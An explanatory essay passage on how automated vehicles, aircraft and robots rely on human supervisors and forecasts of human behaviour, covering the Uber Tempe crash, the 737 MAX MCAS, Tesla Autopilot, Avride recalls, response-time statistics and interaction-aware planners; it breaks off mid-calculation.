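The delay has attracted a lot of attention, but removing it alone would have changed little. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph) and was about 22 m from the point of impact. With braking that builds up at 5 m/s³, a car needs

$$\frac{7}{5} = 1.4 \text{ s}$$

to reach 7 m/s², and this car had only 1.2 s left. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash. By the same calculation, those two changes, without the delay, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. She might also have walked a little further out of the way.

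The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking would probably have done better still. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, with the system braking about 1.4 s before impact. The car missed her in 17 of them because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are optimistic. But Uber's design switched the Volvo system off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to handle conflicting commands.

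### What Uber expected of the operator

Uber knew that its software was unfinished and counted on the operator to handle emergencies. The software gave no alert when it first detected an emergency, so she had to see the hazard herself. In a test at the same hour a few days later, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 194 m away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have given the operator several seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

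The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began 6 s before impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and lasted 5 s. She began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 s afterwards.

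Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 s later. At that pace, even an alert issued when the software first recognised the emergency would have come too late. The software couldn't warn her sooner because its forecast didn't put the pedestrian in the car's path. The alert and the automatic braking both depended on that wrong forecast, so the only independent safeguard was the operator's own view of the road.

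Uber had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company reviewed video from inside its cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use. Others probably broke it too, because Uber checked infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had mainly logged events on a laptop, but might well have noticed the operator using a phone.

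The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. Long experience with a system that usually works makes people less watchful, an effect that investigators call automation complacency. So a company might correctly predict that new operators will watch the road closely, but be wrong about the same operators six months later, partly because the software has improved.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The software's prediction of the pedestrian's movement and the assumption that the operator would be watching failed separately, and getting either one right would probably have prevented the crash. Correcting the software has the more lasting benefit, since it doesn't require someone to stay alert through thousands of uneventful trips.

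### Pilots and the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, followed a fixed rule. It did not learn from data and was not AI. During manual flight with the flaps up, it moved the horizontal surface on the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS made no forecasts, but Boeing forecast human behaviour in its safety assessment, which assumed that pilots would promptly counteract MCAS if it activated by mistake.

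According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, which explains why some accounts of the crashes give the assumption as three seconds and others as four. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists Boeing's other assumptions: that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill, and would immediately adjust the tail to relieve the force on the controls. Boeing based these on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

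These assumptions also affected the aircraft's design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, found that because of this rating, Boeing didn't have to analyze more rigorously how the system could fail. MCAS also didn't have to compare readings from both of the aircraft's sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

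Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the nose drop. A faulty sensor also sets off other warnings, which the test left out.

On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had to deal with several problems at once. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots used switches on their control columns to bring it back up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew stopped fully countering it. All 189 people on board died.

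Boeing's test of a single MCAS activation could not show that the response Boeing expected from a competent pilot could lead to another. When pilots used their switches to correct the aircraft, they also reset MCAS, which would then activate again if the sensor still read too high. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

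A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. They stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to do so, according to ThePrint. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that both crews took about eight seconds to first respond. KNKT considered the delay understandable because the pilots first pulled back on the control column and were reacting to its growing weight, without knowing that MCAS was the cause.

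This comparison supports part of the argument that better piloting could have saved the aircraft. KNKT also found that the first officer on the fatal flight was unfamiliar with the emergency checklist and had shown similar weaknesses in training. But the earlier crew's captain had discussed the aircraft's faults with an engineer before take-off, and an off-duty crew member helped in the cockpit. Safety depends on luck if the assessment requires every crew to perform as well as that one, and much faster.

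### Evidence that Boeing already had

Boeing had seen a slow response years before the crashes. In November 2012, one of its engineers described simulator trials of a runaway tail surface during a tight turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with it in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

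According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the result, describing about 4 s as a "typical" reaction time and noting that a reaction slower than 10 s would be catastrophic. If the two pilots in the engineer's email were the whole sample, the "typical" time came from only one of them. Both were also test pilots in a simulator, who presumably expected something to go wrong. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and the two most senior managers of the 737 MAX programme said that they hadn't known either. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but on this point it quotes Boeing's own documents. According to CBS News, Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

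After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by experts from its own staff, NASA and other civil aviation authorities, published as JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a passage quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the reviewers reported that they had found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a fault.

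After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the fault and which switches to use. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports Peter DeFazio's account of the FAA's reasoning. According to DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions and react successfully within 10 seconds. It also projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if nobody corrected the flight-control problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

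On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the electric trim motor and, according to the flight data, apparently used them after the second activation. But the aircraft was still set to point nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was evidently working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. The pilots had carried out the central step of the prescribed response, so an assessment that checked only whether pilots find the right switch would have counted this as a success.

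### Testing an assumption about pilots

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that safety assessments that assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly should consider every alert and indication the pilots might face at the same time. If pilots might respond differently from what the manufacturer assumed, the manufacturer should change the design, procedures or training to limit the consequences. The NTSB wanted both done for the 737 MAX and all other large passenger aircraft certified in the US.

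It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its certification rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The remaining recommendations were for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alarms go off together.

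For MCAS, such a test would start with a false sensor reading and reproduce all its effects in the cockpit. It would use ordinary airline crews who didn't know which fault was coming, and it would continue through repeated activations. This would be a closed-loop test of the supervisor's behaviour, and its most useful results would be the slowest responses and the wrong ones.

### Tesla drivers who passed the attention checks

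Tesla's Autopilot depends on a much larger group of supervisors, who are ordinary car owners. It steers within a lane and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA investigated whether drivers were doing so (file number EA22002). *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

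For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least 5 s in 59 of them, and at least 10 s in 19. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These data cover only crashes, so they can't show how often Autopilot drivers step in successfully. They do show that a driver can have ample time and still fail to react. NHTSA also found that the drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so Tesla's checks weren't measuring whether drivers were ready to act.

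NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and judged it an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where and how people could use it. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer, and its automatic steering switched off if they pushed harder. Other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

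It could also leave them unsure who was steering. In 55 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off automatic steering by accident, without noticing, while the car continued to control its speed. Almost all of these cars crashed within 5 s.

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings and reduce this confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to check whether the recall had worked.

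### Avride's lane changes

Avride, a robotaxi company that offers rides through Uber's app in Dallas, kept trained operators in its cars. *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), by the regulator NHTSA, describes 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat during every crash. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects.

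Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company wrote that its cars could veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving enough room. It traced the problem to conditions in which the system might carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The operator could then have too little time to prevent a collision.

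The wording resembles Zoox's "inaccurately confident prediction", but Avride doesn't specify what its system was confident about. The software may have forecast that the other driver would make room, or it may have planned a bad path without making such a forecast. A better predictor would help only in the first case.

Even an alert operator might not react in time. For example, if two cars, each 2 m wide, are side by side in the middle of 3.6 m lanes, they are 1.6 m apart. If one changes lanes, moving sideways at 1 m/s, it hits the other in 1.6 s. For much of that time, the manoeuvre looks like an ordinary lane change. The operator has to check the next lane, realise that the software isn't going to yield, and steer back before the cars collide. An operator who needs 3 s, as the one in Tempe did after an alert, would react too late.

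That doesn't explain all 16 crashes. A stopped vehicle or a stationary object ahead would often be visible for longer, but the operators didn't prevent those collisions either. They may have been inattentive, or they may have waited too long to overrule the software because they expected it to brake as it usually did. Without a count of successful interventions, we also can't tell how reliable the operators were overall.

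Avride had dealt with the lane-change fault before the investigation opened, through three software updates that it released between January and March 2026 and finished installing on 27 April. The updates restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the system identified a possible conflict. A later update added a collision warning for the operator. The restrictions are more useful than the warning because they act before the car leaves its lane. The warning has to come early enough for the operator to react, and it may not come at all if it relies on the same confident misjudgement as the manoeuvre.

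### Why an average response time is the wrong figure

A takeover succeeds only if the supervisor's response time, $T_r$, is shorter than the time available, $T_a$. The figure that a safety analysis needs is therefore

$$P(T_r > T_a),$$

the probability that the response comes too late. An average of $T_r$ doesn't provide this, because the danger comes from the slowest responses.

Suppose, for illustration, that supervisors' response times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses. The median is 3 s and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, which makes the mean 3.4 s. If the machine allows supervisors 3.4 s to respond, about 40% of responses will be late. If it allows 6 s, nearly twice the mean, about 8% will be late, and at 10 s the share falls to 0.8%.

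If some supervisors are tired or looking elsewhere, the standard deviation of the logarithm might rise to 0.7 while the median stays at 3 s. The mean would then rise only to 3.8 s, which would be easy to miss in a small study, but the share of responses slower than 10 s would rise from 0.8% to 4.3%.

Real data are harder to summarise, because some people never respond. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 never stopped MCAS, so an average of how long crews took to stop it can't include them. Leaving them out would make the remaining crews look more representative than they are. A fair summary would report the share of people who never responded and the slow end of the distribution, such as the time within which 99% of people had regained control.

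The acceptable rate of late responses depends on how often people will have to intervene. The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX allowed for one crew in 100 to fail. If the fault is common enough, that rate could lead to many failures when an entire fleet flies for decades.

The two times in the formula also depend on each other. On the 737 MAX, a faulty sensor set off confusing alarms, which slowed the pilots, and repeated nose-down commands, which left them less time. A study that measures responses to a clear alert in otherwise normal conditions would overestimate the pilots' chances of reacting in time. The operator's 3 s takeover in Tempe has the same limitation, because she was responding to an alert about a routine disengagement, with no pedestrian in front of the car.

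### Monitoring the supervisor

One reply is that cameras and other sensors can check whether supervisors are paying attention, and warn them or stop the car if they aren't. The Tempe crash is a good argument for this. Uber already had a camera pointing at the operator, but nobody was using it to check her attention as she drove. If a monitor had sounded an alarm whenever she looked down for 2 s, it would have gone off about 4 s before impact. With her earlier response time of 3 s, she would have taken control about a second before impact, probably soon enough to make the collision less severe but perhaps not to avoid it.

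The monitor would have been more useful much earlier, since monitoring is better at taking an inattentive person off the job than at preventing an accident in the last few seconds. On her first pass along the same road, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 s. If a system had reported this to a supervisor at Uber, the supervisor could have ended the trip then.

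But a driver can pass a monitoring system's checks without paying attention. The Tesla drivers had satisfied Tesla's system and still failed to brake, and a person can look straight at the road while thinking about something else. In its comments to the regulator, NTSB (2021) noted that people are generally poor at monitoring tasks that need sustained attention. At the time there were no minimum standards for when a driver-monitoring system should give an alert, what kind it should give or whether the system needed backup sensors. The NTSB had asked NHTSA to help develop such standards.

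Supervisors also need more than attention. The Lion Air pilots were fully engaged, with their hands on the controls, and a camera would have shown them working hard, but they were working on the wrong problem. The NTSB describes an automated shuttle in Las Vegas that had a minor crash on its first day of service. Its attendant was paying attention but couldn't easily reach the manual controller. Avride's operators might have been watching perfectly and still had less than two seconds to react.

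Driver monitoring is worth having, but it can't justify a design that gives the supervisor too little time or information. Giving the supervisor more time helps more, and the simplest way to do that is to slow the vehicle down. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it cut its maximum speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. It also put a second person back in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

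Take a pedestrian in the road 107 m ahead, the distance at which the radar first detected the woman in Tempe, and a car that brakes at 7 m/s². At 45 mph, the supervisor has to start braking within

$$\frac{107 - 28.9}{20.1} \approx 3.9 \text{ s},$$

where 28.9 m is the stopping distance and 20.1 m/s is the speed. At 25 mph, the same calculation gives 8.8 s. With the first set of illustrative response times above, the share of supervisors who brake too late falls from about 30% to less than 2%, without anyone becoming more attentive.

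## Robots that expect people to make way

Slowing down gives people more time to react, but a robot that slows for every possible conflict may never get through a crowd. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this freezing robot problem in pedestrian crowds. One remedy is to predict that people will step aside for the robot, as they do for each other. The robot can then move, but its safety depends partly on whether people step aside.

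### Why every path looks blocked

A simple way to forecast a crowd is to forecast each person separately from their recent motion. The uncertainty grows the further ahead the forecast extends. If a pedestrian's sideways speed is uncertain by 0.3 m/s (one standard deviation), the 95% range for their position after 3 s extends about 1.8 m to either side. A few such ranges side by side are enough to span a room and leave no clear path through it.

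Forecasting each person more precisely works in a sparse crowd, but Trautman and Krause argued that the problem has little to do with the quality of the individual forecasts. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. Even with a perfect forecast of where each of them would walk if it weren't there, the robot would find no gap. It would have to go around the whole group, even if they were willing to let it through.

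Such detours can themselves be dangerous. In one cafeteria trial, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. The recorded tracks show people in the same crowd passing between one another.

### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's solution was to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecast everyone's paths jointly. Let $f^R$ be the robot's path, $f^1, \dots, f^n$ the paths of the people around it, and $z$ the measurements so far. The joint forecast is

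$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) \propto \psi \; p(f^R \mid z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f^i \mid z).$$

The terms on the right, apart from $\psi$, are the separate forecasts. The factor $\psi$ makes a combination of paths less likely if it brings any two members of the crowd too close together. For each pair, at each moment, it includes the term

$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between them, $h$ controls the width of the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls its strength.

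When two people walk side by side towards the robot, each of the three is most likely to go straight on. Those paths collide, so $\psi$ nearly rules out that combination. If both people move 20 cm aside, each person's path is slightly less likely, but the combination avoids the penalty and is more probable overall. The planner picks the most probable combination, carries out the first step of the robot's path, and then replans.

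The method could go wrong because the planner selects the people's paths along with the robot's, so it acts as though they had already agreed to do their share of making way. If there is a 30% chance that one of them won't move, the most probable combination of paths leaves out that possibility.

### Trials in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on lunchtime crowds at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488, using four planners and, for comparison, people steering the robot by remote control.

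People can't make way for a robot they haven't noticed, and the robot's first design was nearly invisible to diners once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a head with a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

The team counted a run as unsafe if a test operator stopped the robot because it came within 1 m of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision. The planner that forecast each person separately was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%). The basic joint planner was unsafe in 25 of 89 (28%), and a version that also modelled people's destinations, such as the pizza counter, was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19%). The planner that forecast people separately also had information about destinations, so the basic joint planner was unsafe less often even though it used a cruder model of each person.

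These totals exaggerate the difference because the separate planner faced denser crowds. The team reported results by crowd density, which allows a rough correction. If the joint planners had faced the separate planner's mix of densities, the better one would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs and the basic one in about 42%. So joint forecasting probably cut the unsafe share by a third to a half, rather than by the factor of two or three in the raw totals. The corrected figures are approximate, since some of the densest groups contain only two or three runs.

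A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever it forecast a likely collision within the next half second. It was always safe, but it made no progress in crowds above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both joint planners also consistently failed.

The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, so some diners may have been making way for the operator. The robot was also slow, with a top speed of 0.3 m/s under the straight-line planner. It could stop from that speed in half a second, within about 8 cm. A robot moving that slowly can wrongly expect someone to step aside and still avoid hurting them, which a car at driving speed often can't do.

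### Planning for an effect on another driver

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a virtual-reality study of human drivers meeting an automated car at junctions, quotes a description of driving as "the presentation of action, a request for reaction". For example, a driver who edges into a lane is asking other drivers to react. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that does this deliberately.

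The planner treats the other driver as someone who maximises a known reward, $R_H$, which covers such things as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. The designers estimated its weights with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from recorded driving to the goals that would best explain it. If $x^0$ is the current situation and $u_R$ is the automated car's planned sequence of actions, the driver's forecast response is

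$$u_H^*(x^0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H).$$

The car then chooses the plan that works best for its own reward, $R_R$, once the driver has responded:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(x^0, u_R)\big).$$

The first optimisation is nested inside the second. A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, but this one may merge in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. It also learned to block two lanes so that a driver would move into a third, and to back up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first, although nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually.

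Dragan, who helped design the planner, reports in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that a car in a driving simulator study achieved a significantly higher reward with this planner than when it treated people as obstacles. The result is evidence that the car could influence people, but it doesn't establish that the influence was safe, because the reward measures how well the car met its own objectives. Participants also watched the road from above on a screen, much as in a video game, without the sense of danger or motion that affects how people drive.

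The driver model does badly on real traffic. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt it and tested it on 5,581 lane changes drones recorded on German motorways. They tried to fit a separate model to each driver, but the fitting failed in 2,302 cases. They then put each of the remaining 3,279 models back into the situation it had been fitted to, with perfect knowledge of what the surrounding vehicles would do.

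| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The predicted collisions are the most striking errors, but wrongly predicting that a driver will stay in their lane may be more dangerous. An automated car will keep clear of a driver who is predicted to crash, but it may pull up alongside one who is predicted to stay in their lane, just as that driver moves over.

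The rebuilt model covered only the next fifth of a second and simplified how cars steer, and these design choices may explain some of the failures. The test provides little evidence of how often the original planner would cause a crash, but it does show that a driver model can produce convincing behaviour in a simulator and still be wrong about most real lane changes.

### When the driver doesn't yield

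Suppose that an automated car merges 10 m ahead of a car that is travelling 5 m/s faster. If the driver behind brakes at 4 m/s², their car gets

$$\frac{5^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 3.1 \text{ m}$$

closer before the speeds match. The driver therefore has about 1.4 s to start braking. Someone who reacts in half a second will stop closing with more than 4 m to spare. Someone who glances at a phone for 2 s will hit the automated car without having braked at all.

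The automated car could try to avoid a collision by speeding up. At 2 m/s², the gap would shrink by about 6.3 m before the car matched the other car's speed, so it would have to start accelerating within 0.75 s of merging. Even an attentive driver shows no response for the first half second, which leaves the planner a quarter of a second to detect that this driver isn't going to brake. If there is traffic ahead, the car can't speed up. Before the merge, it could have handled a distracted driver by waiting and going in behind, but the plan gave up that option by assuming the driver would respond.

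A driver who has seen the car and refuses to yield can be more dangerous than a distracted one, because they may accelerate and close the gap faster. The model also lets the driver respond to the car's whole plan as though they knew it in advance, the same mistake that made conditioned forecasts too optimistic about accelerating into a junction.

The way the planner chooses a manoeuvre adds to the danger. It compares many options and picks the one with the best forecast outcome, so it tends to favour manoeuvres where the model overestimates the driver's willingness to give way. A model that is right on average can therefore be wrong more often about the plans the car carries out.

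One way to reduce the risk is to find out what kind of driver is there before committing to a manoeuvre. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had the car probe other drivers to estimate their driving style or attention level, for example by inching forward at a junction. Sadigh and colleagues give the car the reward

$$H(b^t) - H(b^{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

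where $b^t$ is its current set of probabilities for the different kinds of driver, $H$ measures how uncertain they are, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of making progress. The first two terms reward actions that reduce the uncertainty.

Probing is useful as long as the car can still abandon the manoeuvre. Inching forward at low speed usually leaves room to stop, whereas edging into a motorway lane may force someone to brake. A driver's reaction to a probe can also become outdated, because someone who was watching the road a second ago may have looked away. A planner can allow for some of this by lowering its confidence in the driver model when the driver does something unexpected.

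*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* argues that this kind of planning can lead people towards safer outcomes. That is plausible for some manoeuvres. If the car backs up at a junction and the other driver doesn't respond, the cars are still further apart than before, although backing up could surprise anyone behind. But if the car merges in front of a driver who doesn't respond, that driver may crash into it. Before a planner relies on influence, it should check that the car could still avoid a collision if the person did nothing.

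### When people learn that the machine always yields

A car that never relies on anyone yielding avoids this problem, but if drivers learn that it will always give way, they have a reason to push in front of it. In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) modeled this process mathematically and concluded that a machine designed for the worst case can increase the risk for everyone.

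In the model, a person and a machine each either cooperate (C) or act aggressively (D). $R_{DC}$ is the reward for being aggressive towards someone who cooperates, and the other rewards follow the same pattern. The model assumes that pushing ahead of someone who yields is better than mutual caution ($R_{DC} > R_{CC}$), and that yielding to an aggressive opponent is better than a clash ($R_{CD} > R_{DD}$). People gradually adopt whichever behaviour has been paying off. Under one standard learning rule, if the machine always cooperates, the share $p$ of people who cooperate changes at the rate

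$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_{CC} - R_{DC}).$$

The last bracket is negative, so $p$ falls towards zero and eventually almost everyone pushes ahead. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under a mixture of three learning rules.

Whether this makes the road more dangerous depends on the situation. The figures below estimate the risk as crashes per 100,000 simulated encounters between two cars on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. The simulations use different speeds and other settings to represent four kinds of encounter.

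| Kind of encounter | Both cautious | Only the machine cautious | Both aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with stop signs | 78 | 109 | 147 |
| Narrow, hazardous road | 147 | 134 | 172 |
| Lane change | 58 | 73 | 150 |
| High-speed lane change | 57 | 44 | 77 |

As drivers learn to exploit the machine, the risk rises by 40% at the junction and by 26% in the ordinary lane change. It falls in the other two situations, where it is safer for one driver to go first than for both to hesitate. In all four situations, a cautious machine facing an aggressive driver is safer than when both are aggressive. The model therefore supports the claim that caution can backfire, but only in some situations.

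The increase also depends on how the machine yields. In the simulation, the cautious car has to move onto the gravel, where it may crash. A robotaxi that waits at a stop line doesn't take a comparable risk, though one that brakes hard for a car cutting in might. The model also assumes that drivers largely ignore the chance of a crash when they choose how to behave.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the machine should sometimes refuse to yield, so that drivers no longer benefit from aggression. Based on their figures for the junction, it would have to refuse in at least 26% of encounters. Once everyone had learned to cooperate, the risk would be about 86 crashes per 100,000 encounters, compared with 109 for the machine that always yields. But if drivers were already aggressive when the machine began refusing at that rate, the risk would first rise to about 119. The proposed method has the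 machine yield even less often while people are uncooperative, which would increase clashes further. A company using it would accept more crashes now in return for better behaviour later, based on a model that nobody has tested on real roads.

Designers may have gentler ways to keep a machine from always yielding. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) simulated an automated car and a human-driven car that had to merge into each other's lanes. They varied how much weight the automated car's planner gave to the other driver's interests, using six settings. In tests with 21 participants, both cars merged faster when the planner balanced the two drivers' interests. The study measured merging times over short encounters, so it can't show whether drivers would eventually learn to take advantage of such a car.

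### What people have actually done

The direct evidence of exploitation comes mainly from laboratory games. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which software agents that always cooperated joined groups of people. The people took advantage of them, and most eventually stopped cooperating. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they realised they were dealing with a machine. Neither experiment involved traffic, where taking advantage of a machine can get someone hurt.

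In one harmless example from the cafeteria trials, a diner was inspecting the robot as its software started up, and the robot began turning on the spot to look for a clear path. The diner worked out what it was doing and kept moving to stay in front of it. If a robot always avoids people, anyone can hold it in place, whether or not they gain anything from it.

The best recent evidence from public roads is that drivers leave shorter gaps when they cut in ahead of a Waymo. This fits the theory, except that the very shortest gaps, which an aggressive driver would be most likely to take, were rarer ahead of a Waymo.

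The drivers who changed their behaviour over repeated simulated encounters were adapting to a car that tried to slow them down. People may adapt to a machine that tries to influence them just as they adapt to one that always yields, so making a car more assertive doesn't determine how drivers will treat it.

A robotaxi can be firm about taking its turn and still be able to avoid a crash. At a junction where it has priority, it can set off promptly and brake only if the other driver fails to stop. A driver who knows this can still force their way through, but most drivers will see clearly that the car is about to go. Setting off promptly should also reduce the stop-and-start driving that people showed in the simulator around a car that always yielded.

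Robotaxi companies could measure how much drivers exploit their cars by monitoring the same streets over many months and checking whether drivers cut in closer and whether the cars have to brake harder. They need these measurements anyway to recalibrate their forecasts.

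## A drone that lowers its confidence when a walker surprises it

When a machine's forecast is wrong about the person in front of it, the machine has to detect the failure within a second or so and then plan more cautiously. Months of measurements can show a robotaxi company that drivers in general have changed, but they are too slow for this. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does this for a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flying through a room where someone is walking. The system measures how badly its model is predicting the walker's movements and widens its forecast of where the walker might go accordingly, without working out what the model has left out.

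### A score for every step

The drone's predictor assumes that the walker is heading for a known place by the shortest route. It gives each possible step $u$ a score, $Q(u)$, which is minus the total distance the person would cover by taking that step and then walking straight to the goal. The probability of the step is

$$P(u \mid \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}.$$

Researchers call this the noisily rational model because it assumes that people usually do what serves their goal but sometimes do something else. The number $\beta$ controls how often they do what serves their goal. At $\beta = 0$, every step is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best steps become more likely than the rest. The planner that merged in front of other drivers used the extreme case, in which each of those drivers always takes the best action.

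A one-metre step straight towards a distant goal adds nothing to the total distance. A one-metre step sideways adds about a metre, so its score is about 1 lower. At $\beta = 10$, the sideways step is about 22,000 times less likely than the straight one. At $\beta = 0.05$, it is only about 5% less likely. Standing still adds no distance either, so the formula makes a pause as likely as a step straight ahead, and the forecast already includes the possibility that someone stops.

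Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model fits, whereas cognitive scientists usually interpret it as a measure of how rational a person is. Someone who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but the detour has a low probability under a model that doesn't include the spill.

### One surprising step

The predictor keeps a probability, $b(\beta)$, for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After every observed step, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

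$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid \beta')\, b(\beta')}.$$

Take a simplified case with only two values of $\beta$, 5 and 0.1, and two possible actions, an expected one and a surprising one whose $Q$ is lower by 1. The chance of the surprising action is $1/(1+e^{5}) \approx 0.0067$ if $\beta = 5$, and $1/(1+e^{0.1}) \approx 0.475$ if $\beta = 0.1$. If the predictor starts with a probability of 0.9 on $\beta = 5$, the forecast chance of a surprise is

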